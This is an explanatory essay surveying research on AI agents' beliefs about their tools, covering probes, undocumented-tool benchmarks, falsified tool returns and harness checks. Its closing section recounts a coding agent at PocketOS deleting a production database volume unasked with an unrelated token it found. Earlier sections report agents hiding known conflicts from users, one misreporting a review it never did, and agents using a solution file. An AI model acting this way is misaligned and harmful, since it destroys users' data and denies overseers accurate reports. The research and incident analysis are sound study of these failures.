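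The researchers measured "internal beliefs" in four steps.

1. They ran many games in which they knew the hidden fact, and recorded the activity in the model's middle layers just before it chose an action.
2. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula $f(h) = Wh + b$, to predict the hidden fact from this activity $h$. The model itself did not change.
3. They tested the probe on games it had not seen.
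4. Separately, they asked the model the same question in words.

An internal belief here is information that a simple formula, called a probe, can recover from the model's activity, whether or not it affects what the model does or writes. To check that the probe wasn't doing the reasoning, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in the prompt. This second formula came close to matching the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which can nearly be worked out by counting past moves.

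The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. For four of the five hidden facts, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a weaker method. As a game went on, changes in the models' internal beliefs matched correct updating on new evidence less and less. In the repeated game, the match had fallen to less than half its initial level by round 10.

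The gap between belief and action was larger. Suppose action A earns 9 points if the opponent plays B and 4 otherwise, while action B earns 8 if the opponent plays A and 4 otherwise. A player who thinks the opponent will play B 70% of the time should expect 7.5 points from A and 5.2 from B, so they should choose A. In the repeated game, applying this calculation to the decoded beliefs would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models also did worse than if they had acted on their stated beliefs, so a model could give a good estimate when asked and still not act on it. They also favoured whichever action was labelled "A". Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not reliably earn them more points.

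These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. In the repeated game, models were told to answer with a single letter and no explanation, whereas agents usually reason before they call a tool. Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller gap in leading commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

An agent asked whether a function deletes files permanently may leave out information the model has encoded, and its answer may not predict the agent's next call. Asking can also change what the agent does next, because the answer becomes part of the text it continues from. Probes avoid some of these problems, but they require access to the model's internals and training examples with known answers, and most people who use commercial models have neither. They can instead ask the agent to predict exactly what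 a harmless call will return, then run the call and compare, which at least tests the belief against the tool.

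## Agents given tools with missing documentation

Hallinan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Samaya AI, a company that builds research agents for finance, released *OpaqueToolsBench* in February 2026. The benchmark studies hidden rules in tools rather than puzzles. It tests whether an agent can find out what an undocumented tool does and whether a model can turn that experience into a description that works.

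Samaya AI's *When Tool Documentation Falls Short* gives examples from finance. Two tools may both return a company figure labelled "revenue", though one is as reported under accounting rules and the other is standardised. A price feed that looks live may run an hour behind. An agent that doesn't know this can follow a sensible procedure and still give the wrong reason for a fall in a share price.

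### Functions, chess engines and search tools

The benchmark has three environments. The first uses queries and functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models choose the right function and fill in its inputs. Hallinan and colleagues renamed the functions `function_1`, `function_2` and so on, and gave the agent one of three levels of documentation:

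- the new name and nothing else
- the new name and the true description, but no parameter names
- the new name and the parameter names, but no description.

In the second environment, the agent plays chess by choosing which of several functions will pick its move. One version has four functions, each of which runs the chess program Stockfish at a rating of 2400, a master's level, in one phase of the game and returns a random legal move in every other phase. The other version has three functions, which run Stockfish at ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400, so the 2400-rated one is always the best choice. The agent isn't told any of this.

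In the third environment, agents get hard research questions and nine search tools that each search an undisclosed part of a document collection, such as academic papers or news. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection. The functions and chess engines are opaque only because their documentation is missing, whereas the search tools are also intrinsically opaque.

### Two ways to write the missing documentation

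In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a model practised with each new API in a series of trials and kept a memory of its successes and failures. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an agent that also practised, trying out faulty MCP tools dozens of times and rewriting their descriptions, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

The main rival in the benchmark is Play2Prompt, which tests each tool on its own. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, have a model call the tool with different inputs until some calls work. The model then works backwards and invents a question that each working call would answer. An invented question scores

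$$R = R_q - \lambda P,$$

where $R_q$ rates its clarity and its fit with the call, $P$ is how well the model answers it using the old description, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The minus sign favours questions that the model gets wrong, since these expose what the description leaves out. The program then revises the description repeatedly and keeps the version with which the model answers most of the questions.

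Play2Prompt worked well on the models of its time when the tools already had ordinary documentation. On BFCL, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 85.9% to 92.9% and GPT-4o's from 92.4% to 94.9%. But working backwards from a tool's output to a question can also confirm a mistake. A model that mistakes a delayed price feed for a live one will invent the question "What is the share price now?" and record an hour-old price as the right answer.

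ToolObserver, the method Hallinan and colleagues propose, learns from whole tasks instead.

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current descriptions, which may be blank. The program saves each trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, calls and returns.
2. A second model, the editor, reads the trajectories in batches of ten and proposes new descriptions for each batch.
3. The editor compares the proposals from all the batches and merges what recurs. Its instructions for chess say to treat a behaviour that appears in only one or two proposals as probable noise.
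4. The new descriptions replace the old ones, and the agent starts again.

This is the offline mode, used for chess and search with at most three rounds. The editor receives feedback on each attempt. For search, the feedback is whether the final answer was correct, and for chess, it is Stockfish's evaluation of the position after ten moves. The agent then gets new questions and positions.

The online mode, used for the BFCL functions, has no correct answers and no merging. The agent attempts a single query, the editor reads the trajectory and rewrites the descriptions, and the agent tries the same query again. This repeats until the editor changes nothing, for up to ten rounds. The editor is told to count a description as accurate if the call succeeded and returned what one would expect. It can therefore correct a wrong guess when a call returns an error message or a strange result, but not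 when it returns an hour-old price that looks like any other.

### Functions called without arguments

When the documentation contained only function names, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, answered 80% of the BFCL queries correctly with descriptions written by ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. EasyTool, which condenses existing documentation into short instructions without running the tool, scored zero because it had nothing to condense. Play2Prompt also used about 7.5 times as many tokens as ToolObserver for exploration because it tests every function, including those the query doesn't need.

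When the agents had the true descriptions but no parameter names, they scored zero at first because they kept calling the functions with no arguments, even though their instructions told them to try plausible inputs if they were unsure. A blank parameter list looks the same as the list of a function that takes no inputs, and the agents apparently read it that way, much as some Facebook users took missing posts to mean that their friends hadn't posted. The descriptions should have made them doubt this, since a function that fetches the weather for a city needs the city as an input.

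ToolObserver raised the score in this condition to 0.86, close to the 0.95 that agents reached with full documentation. Failed calls probably supplied the information it needed, because most BFCL functions are written in Python, whose usual error for a missing argument names the argument. If so, the agents had the same information but repeated the call anyway, and it helped only after the editor added it to the description.

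Some of the gains on BFCL may come from repetition, because the online mode gives an agent several attempts at the same query it is scored on. The comparison doesn't include an agent that retries with the old descriptions, even though restarts alone often succeeded in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. But repetition can't explain much of the result with missing parameter names, because the agents were already repeating themselves there.

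The choice of editor matters a good deal, especially for a weaker agent. On queries where the agent had several functions to choose from and was given only their names, GPT-5 scored 0.64 when GPT-5 edited the descriptions and 0.62 when the smaller GPT-5 mini did. GPT-5 mini scored 0.62 with GPT-5 as editor but 0.54 when it edited the descriptions itself. GPT-5 mini made the calls in both cases, so most of its disadvantage here came from interpreting the results less well.

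### Chess engines with invented characters

For chess, Hallinan and colleagues recorded how often the agent chose the best engine for the position and calculated a rating from 300 full games.

| Descriptions | Right phase specialist | Rating | Strongest of three engines | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 728 | 24.9% | 1572 |
| EasyTool | 23.2% | 761 | 24.9% | 1584 |
| Play2Prompt | 35.8% | 966 | 0.25% | 1622 |
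| ToolObserver | 40.1% | 1020 | 29.1% | 1756 |
| True descriptions | 64.4% | 1411 | 100% | 2341 |

An agent that picked among the four phase specialists at random would be right 25% of the time, so ToolObserver's 40.1% is a real improvement over chance. The gain is about two fifths of what true descriptions provided. Even with true descriptions, GPT-5 chose correctly in only about two thirds of positions, perhaps because it had to count the pieces on the board to apply them.

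With the three engines of different strength, ToolObserver was right slightly less than a third of the time, which is worse than random choice. Its descriptions raised the rating, but the agent didn't learn from them which engine was strongest. The ratings are also less certain than they look, because the researchers only shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times. That removes the effect of meeting strong opponents early but doesn't show how another 300 games would have gone.

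The paper prints the descriptions themselves, which one can set beside the truth.

| Engine | How it behaves | What ToolObserver's description recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Strong with 26 or more pieces besides the kings, otherwise random | Limiting the damage in bad or simplified positions, especially endgames |
| Middlegame | Strong with 14 to 25 pieces, otherwise random | Stabilising dynamic middlegames |
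| Endgame | Strong with 8 to 13 pieces, otherwise random | Precise play in simplified positions, especially rook endgames |
| Late endgame | Strong with fewer than 8 pieces, otherwise random | Holding calm, technical endgames |
| 1200 | Weakest | Decisive, forcing moves |
| 1800 | Middling | Building and keeping up an attack |
| 2400 | Strongest | Defence and consolidation |

Three of the four phase specialists have descriptions that match roughly the right part of the game. The opening engine's description is badly wrong, as it recommends the engine for endgames, where its moves are random. It also warns that the engine can make "superficial material grabs in quiet endings". This attributes a temperament to random moves, and is about as close to a folk theory as anything in the agent research.

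The descriptions of the other three engines are wrong in a similar way: the editor gave each engine its own style, although all three are the same program playing at different levels. Hallinan and colleagues present this as a nuance that ToolObserver learned. It more likely comes from the editor's instructions, which were to explain when to use each tool, compare tools for particular situations rather than judge them absolutely, and avoid naming other tools in the final text. The sample description in the instructions begins "Best for tactical positions" and ends with a weakness. All seven learned descriptions also begin with "Best" and go on to weaknesses. This format suits tools with different strengths, but it leaves little room to say that one engine is better in every position.

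The feedback may have added to the problem, because the editor judged the engines partly by the position after ten moves, which the agent could have reached using several engines. *ToolMem* (2025) starts with a memory organised by proficiency level, a format that might suit such engines better. Agents update this memory from feedback on a tool's output.

Play2Prompt's 0.25% has a different cause. With its descriptions, GPT-5 almost always chose the second-best engine. The description of the weakest engine mentioned a shallow search of about two plies (a ply is one player's move), that of the second-best gave a depth of eight plies, and that of the strongest mentioned a fixed depth without a number. Eight plies is a reasonable choice for an agent that has only these descriptions. It also helped a little, as the rating was 50 points higher than with no descriptions.

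Play2Prompt probably missed the strongest engine's quality because it tested each engine alone. A bad move comes back in the same format as a good one, so the descriptions explain in detail how to write down a position but contain almost nothing about how well the engine plays. Because agents compare tools, a clear description of a mediocre tool can lead them to choose it over a better one.

### Small gains in search

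With nine specialised search tools, GPT-5 answered 18.1% of the questions without tool descriptions, 21.9% with ToolObserver's descriptions and 22.5% with the true ones. It also needed fewer tool calls, 6.3 per question instead of 10. Play2Prompt made almost no difference, at 17.9%.

When the agent also had the tool that searches everything, ToolObserver raised the score only from 21.8% with no descriptions to 22.1%, against 27.8% with true descriptions. This closes a twentieth of the gap, though the paper calls it a significant part. Even if the test used all 830 questions in the collection, chance would typically move a score of this size by about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain. Play2Prompt and EasyTool scored 15.8% and 17.1%, both worse than no descriptions, so an agent may do better with no description than with a misleading one.

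GPT-5 mini's results were erratic. In the version with nine tools, it scored 3.2% with ToolObserver and 7.1% with EasyTool, a gap the paper attributes to chance. ToolObserver's gain of 3.8 points with GPT-5 is about the same size, so it could also be due to chance.

### A useful description that differs from the true one

Hallinan and colleagues also measured how closely the learned descriptions of the BFCL functions resembled the originals. One measure uses a language model to compare meaning, and closer texts score higher. With function names only, the descriptions GPT-5 wrote using ToolObserver scored 0.44 and Play2Prompt's scored 0.51, yet ToolObserver's gave GPT-5 nearly twice the accuracy. The paper says ToolObserver beat its rivals on this measure throughout, but the score it cites, 0.58, is for GPT-5 mini's descriptions.

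These scores alone don't show that an agent can work well with a false theory. Similarity is a poor measure of truth, since a description can repeat most of the original and still get the one important unit wrong. ToolObserver's editor also wrote only one or two sentences, and only about functions that the agent had called. If the average includes functions the agent never called, their missing descriptions would lower the score without affecting the queries.

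The chess descriptions are better evidence, because anyone can compare them with the engines' actual rules. GPT-5 chose the right phase specialist more often with a set of descriptions than with none, even though one description was almost backwards. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, the descriptions were useful despite their errors, but short, correct ones can be much better. With the three engines of different strength, one true sentence about each would have raised the rating from 1756 to 2341.

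### Keeping what the tool returned

An agent could also record what its tools did without forming a theory about them. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, tested this in November. A model first tries a set of tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and a program stores the raw output. During later tasks, the program shows the agent up to three relevant records at each step. Unlike the anonymous functions, these tools have normal documentation, but the agent mostly lacks details of what they return, such as the format of a booking number it must pass to the next tool.

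On 800 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the records raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 41.75% to 49.75%. Play2Prompt reached 46.13% and used more than twice as many tokens. EasyTool reached 48.38%, too close to the records' score to tell which is better. Mao and colleagues didn't test ToolObserver.

Showing the agent records of calls without the returns didn't help, so the benefit came from the returns. Faithful summaries of the returns worked about as well as the raw text. Short notes that the model had written while trying the tools were much worse. On 400 new tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 35.7% with the notes, 43.0% with raw records and 36.4% with neither. The notes had presumably left out details that the next call depended on.

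Random calls with no goal still gave 83% of the improvement, so an agent may not need a clever hypothesis to learn from trying tools like these. Raw outputs would help less with the chess engines, since a single suggested move reveals little about the engine that produced it.

Notes drawn only from successes are a risky basis for documentation. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) gave models notes on procedures that had worked before. In situations where a procedure didn't apply, two such notes raised the model's preference for a similar but wrong tool from 7.3 to 10.7, on a scale based on the model's raw scores. When the notes also included cases where a procedure shouldn't be used, the preference fell to 2.3. ToolObserver's editor at least sees failures as well as successes.

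Tools can't always be tested, for example when they are unsafe to run or handle private data. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a model to write descriptions without running the tool. Its training data included summaries of trials with 991 tools at first, and these were gradually removed. For tools not used in training, its descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step queries from 33.5% to 44.6%.

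For one tool that rates how walkable a place is, the model inferred the valid range of latitudes and the exact text that two options accept. An agent that reads these educated guesses as documentation can't tell which limits were tested. In the same study, EasyTool did worse than the original descriptions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to prompts designed for older models, but EasyTool's strong result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

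All these methods depend on the agent using what it reads. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) added a command to AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of its attempts and called the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it used a solution file left in its working directory in 11% of attempts with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. More reasoning made almost no difference on AppWorld. An agent might avoid such a command because using it looks like cheating, so the result probably overstates how often agents ignore ordinary documentation.

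## Agents given false tool returns

Agents can also hold the general theory that whatever a tool returns is true. This usually serves them well, since search engines mostly find real pages and Python rarely gets a sum wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns something false. The paper discusses overreliance rather than folk theories, and it measured what agents did with the returns, so any belief behind that behavior is inferred.

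### Three tools with falsified returns

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models in six families, ranging from small open models such as GPT-OSS-20B to commercial models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model did three kinds of task, with a different tool for each.

In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions using live web searches, and another model rewrote the results to support a false answer. If the question was who the German chancellor was, the false answer might be plausible ("Olaf Scholz", a former chancellor), unrelated ("11") or invented ("Teslan Fengrave"). The model also removed the correct answer from the results, so agents couldn't find it by searching again.

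In the summary task, agents asked a sub-agent, a second language model, to summarize papers and novels. They received a five-sentence report on each document and never saw the document itself. Some reports replaced a main claim with a false one, for example that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses convolution instead of attention. Others kept the true claims and added a false one.

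In the third task, agents used a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Python ran their code correctly, and then a program changed every number $o$ in the output to

$$o' = s \, o \, r^{d}, \quad \text{with } r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}.$$

Here $p$ sets the size of the error. The exponent $d$ is $+1$ when the number grows and $-1$ when it shrinks, since $r^{-1}$ means dividing by $r$. The factor $s$ is $+1$ if the number keeps its sign and $-1$ if the sign flips. In the plausible condition $p$ lies between 1 and 100, and in the other between 101 and 10,000. Suppose an agent computes 12.5 × 8 = 100 and $p$ is 20, so that $r$ is 1.2. The agent sees 120 if the number grows and 83.333 if it shrinks, or −120 and −83.333 if the sign also flips.

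The factor stays the same throughout a problem, so an agent that reruns the code gets 120 again, as does one that tries 25 × 4 as a check. A better check would be a calculation whose answer the agent already knows, such as 2 + 2. The executor would return 4.8, which reveals both the fault and the factor of 1.2.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. This excludes most cases in which the agent had only the tool's output to rely on.

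### How often agents repeated the falsehoods

All the figures in this table are averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption, plausible falsehood | Override, plausible falsehood | Adoption, other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

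The same model could adopt false results from one tool far more often than from another. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible false calculations but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% of the plausible false calculations, although it solved 93.6% of the problems without help.

Agents did look at what the tools returned. They adopted 56.3% of the plausible false calculation results that had the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of false sums and 57.1% of false logarithms, which are much harder to check mentally. In search, an invented name fooled them more often than an unrelated value, presumably because a name looks like an answer to a question about a person. They seem to have assumed that a return is right unless it looks wrong.

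That assumption is often reasonable. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so search results should correct it on questions such as who holds an office. Models did adopt false results most often for facts that change quickly. But even on questions whose answers never change, false results overrode 53.9% of the models' correct answers. All 14 models correctly identified Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

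With code, an agent has even better reason to trust the tool. Suppose the agent gets 85% of problems right by itself and Python is wrong once in a thousand. When only one of them is right, the odds that it is Python are 0.15 × 0.999 to 0.85 × 0.001, or about 176 to 1. Siding with Python after a single disagreement is therefore reasonable, although it leads to the wrong answer in this experiment. It is less reasonable if Python returns a negative product for two positive numbers, or if the agent keeps working the problem by hand and getting the same answer, which differs from Python's.

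Harder tasks gave mixed results. In questions about long documents, a false report overrode 91.9% of the answers that seven models had got right without it. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions had four options and the models got only 40.3% right without the report. This makes the figure weaker evidence that models abandon answers they have worked out. On arithmetic word problems, the override rate was 21.4%. When six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, false returns from both tools cut their accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

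Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models.

| Model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did somewhat better than the average of the 14, but each answered only once per question and the uncertainty is large. GPT-5.4's override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23.5% to 50%. None of these four models received the false calculations.

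Within the main group, larger models generally adopted fewer falsehoods. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found the opposite with older Qwen2.5 models and a tool that predicts a paper's subject from its place in a citation network. The agent's answer matched the tool's about 60% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smallest of these models often departed from the tool by mistake, so part of the rise may come from larger models using the tool properly. In 83% of cases, though, the agent with the 7-billion model called the tool just once, read the label and never looked at a separate score meant to flag doubtful predictions.

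Misleading tool returns can leave an agent worse off than no returns. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B word problems and a calculator. The model solved 83% of them when the calculator worked, 52% when it returned nothing useful, and 14% when it returned misleading results.

### The same number from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also put the plausible falsehoods into the prompt, either as something the user had found or under the heading "Context". The figures are the rates at which the models adopted the falsehoods.

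| Content | From the tool | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Calculation | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference on average for search results and summaries, but a large difference for calculations. GPT-5.4 nano repeated 60.4% of the false numbers from its executor and 1.0% of those from a user.

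The models may believe that code executors are reliable and that users are bad at arithmetic. The result fits this explanation if believing something means being disposed to act on it. Since the belief is true, models could also easily pick it up from training.

But Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differed in tool access and the structure of the exchange, as well as in the source of the number. The instructions told the model to "use the tool to solve the problem" when it had the executor, and to solve the problem itself when it had no tool. If the user's number came with the no-tool instructions, as the user's search results did, the model had been told to do the calculation itself. With the executor, the model had also written the code, and could rerun it and get the same false number.

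Another result suggests that the models ignored the user's number because they were doing the arithmetic themselves. When the user supplied the correct number, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than when the executor returned it. A model that copied the number would not have made these mistakes. So the comparison shows that agents leave arithmetic to an executor and rarely redo it, which could come from a belief about executors, obedience to the instructions, or both. One could separate these explanations by keeping the instructions fixed and changing only the tool's name and description, for example from a Python interpreter to a colleague's rough estimate.

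Asking models what they trust may not reveal what they will act on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes older models that said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but often bet on the algorithm when they saw how both had performed.

An agent can also misjudge what a return covers, which adoption rates don't capture. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the tool an agent needed to read an application on a financial-aid portal. Gemini 3 Flash called another tool, which returned only data on whether exemptions were consistent, and then wrote that it had reviewed the application and found no sign of a payment schedule. It may have misunderstood the tool or misreported what it had done.

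### Doubts that didn't reach the user

Agents often seemed to notice that something was wrong. They called the tools more often when the returns were false, especially the code executor. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of six models in runs where the answer repeated a plausible falsehood. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning traces are available, mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs with the executor. In 73.0% and 64.2%, they mentioned the correct value but still gave the false one.

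In search, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of cases. The GPT models mentioned one in only 4% to 15% of cases across both tools, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out doubts. The label "conflict" also covers remarks about rounding and formatting, so mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence.

Hardly any of this reached the user. Across search and code, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a falsehood included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of its search answers that repeated a falsehood. Excluding that model, the overall rate falls to 1.5%.

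An agent's answer here is a poor guide to what the model had worked out, just as stated beliefs differed from internal ones in the hidden-rule games. An agent that accepts Python's result over its own arithmetic may be making the sensible bet described above. Hiding the disagreement is harder to defend, since mentioning it in one sentence would have let the user check.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains such failures differently. In that study, 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended with the agent confidently stating something false, which the paper attributes to agents accepting bad data at first sight without noticing a problem. That explanation may fit many of the search runs, but not those of the Qwen models, which noticed the problem and went ahead.

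### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. "Compare" tells the agent to check a return against what it already knows and base its answer on the comparison. "Verify" tells it to make one substantially different check if a return conflicts with what it knows. "Disclose" tells it to report competing claims to the user. The table shows how accurate the models were when returns were correct and how often they adopted plausible falsehoods.

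| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

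Yang and colleagues recommend "verify", which lowered adoption of false information with every tool and barely reduced accuracy. "Compare" lowered adoption further in search and summaries, but it also made agents reject true information. In search, nearly all of the resulting loss in accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The accuracy of each of the other five models changed by less than a percentage point.

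The experiment probably understates what checking can do. Every new search returned the same falsehood and every new calculation was off by the same factor, so a second call could only confirm the error unless the agent tried a sum whose answer it already knew. Real tools are often wrong only some of the time. When Zhang and colleagues misled Qwen2.5-7B early on and then let it retrieve correct pages again, it scored 39.1 on a measure of answer overlap. It scored 44.8 with correct pages throughout and 4.7 with misleading pages throughout.

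Labels on the search results had less effect. When agents were told to consider the source, adoption fell from 75.4% to 72.2% if the false results were labeled "Reuters" and to 72.0% if they were labeled "Reddit". The agents evidently weren't rating Reuters above Reddit, and the instruction to consider sources may have mattered more than the label. A "low" reliability label reduced adoption to 70.3%, while a "high" one left it at 74.9%. Without the instruction, no label had a clear effect. Yang and colleagues tried the labels only on false results, so how much the labels would reduce accuracy is unknown. A search company would also have to know which results are unreliable to label them.

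Further training was disappointing. The researchers trained three models in four ways and tested them on search.

- Fine-tuning on successful runs with correct returns cost GPT-OSS-20B 11.0 points of accuracy and raised its adoption by 12.1 points. Gemma-4-31B adopted 6.1 points less but lost 7.2 points of accuracy.
- Adding examples of agents resisting false returns helped Qwen3-30B, which adopted 4.5 points less for a loss of about 2 points in accuracy. Adoption rose in the other two models.
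- Training on pairs of answers, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models by between 1 and 5 points and cost at most 1.7 points of accuracy.
- Rewarding correct answers kept accuracy within a point of where it started, but adoption fell only in Qwen3-30B.

A fifth method, which trains a model to imitate a teacher on its own answers, cut Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% without lowering adoption. The experiments were small, with a few hundred examples for most methods, and Qwen3-30B wrote the fine-tuning examples for the other models. Training on millions of tool calls might work better.

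A simple classifier of the models' internal activity could almost perfectly distinguish false calculations the models accepted from true ones they accepted, though it may have detected odd-looking numbers rather than any recognition of error. The researchers also tried changing this activity directly. Pushing Qwen3-30B's activity gently in the direction associated with false returns lowered its adoption of those returns from 58% to 45% on 100 problems. Pushing four times as hard reduced its accuracy with correct returns from 100% to 10%.

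### Letting the software decide

All these measures leave the decision to the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) instead gives it to the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls. The paper studies APIs that ignore part of a request and still report success. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 did this in response to at least one plausible mistake, and a misnamed filter could inflate a count up to 691-fold.

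The harness uses two extra queries to detect when an API ignores a filter. Suppose a catalogue holds 150 blood samples, 60 of them from women. A working API counts 60 samples from women and 90 from everyone else, which add up to 150. If the API ignores the filter for sex, it returns 150 for both groups, which add up to 300. The mismatch proves that the API didn't do what the agent asked, though it doesn't reveal the right number.

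Seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with faulty tool results. When the harness warned them that a result had failed a check, they were still wrong in 70.1% of runs. The warning did affect their stated confidence, which fell to 0.43 from 1.00 in fault-free runs. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers dropped to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% between models. Allowing this answer without giving any evidence of a fault made almost no difference.

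So a belief that the tool was right can't fully explain what these agents did. They behaved as if the task required a number and a doubtful one was better than none. Yang and colleagues' agents may have made the same assumption, since their instructions called for a final answer in a fixed format and included no option to leave the question open.

When the harness withheld the failed results, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and for three GPT-5.6 models they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. But the agent then mostly reported that it couldn't determine the count. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, the agent answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. The harness also doesn't detect faults that leave its sums consistent.

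Agents can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) told seven models how often an imperfect partner fails and what each check costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of 324 scenarios. The other six regularly made checks that weren't worth the cost, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of 32 cases where it should have gone ahead without checking. The partners were people and other agents rather than tools, and the models knew the failure rates, which an agent using an opaque tool has to guess.

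## Coding agents that destroyed data on a wrong guess

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. When the founder asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", meaning that it would affect only the copy of the system that developers use for tests.

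The PocketOS agent was wrong about what a command would affect. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI had been wrong about whether a command had succeeded, and Replit's agent had been wrong about whether lost data could be recovered.

### One API call at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
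2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its files. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume. That volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

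The request had no environment field, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the ID or why it thought the volume was a staging one.

Crane had made a similar mistake. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes. He expected a token made for domains to work only on domains, much as the agent apparently expected a deletion made during staging work to affect only staging. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and ran the request, regardless of what either had intended.

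| Question | What the agent or Crane assumed | What Railway's system did |
|---|---|---|
| What will the deletion affect? | Agent, by its later account: staging only | It deleted the volume with the given ID, which held production data |
| What can the token do? | Crane: manage domains | It gave access to everything in the account |
| Can anyone undo the deletion? | Nobody knows what the agent assumed | The dashboard allowed 48 hours, the API none |
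| What happens to the backups? | Crane evidently expected them to survive | They disappeared from the dashboard |

Someone who knew Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, had good reason to expect an undo period from the API too. Eleven days earlier, a customer had used the same request to remove one of two volumes attached to a database and had deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour undo period in the documentation on volumes applied only to the dashboard. The API documentation included the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data," but an agent that read only the page on volumes could have thought the deletion could be undone.

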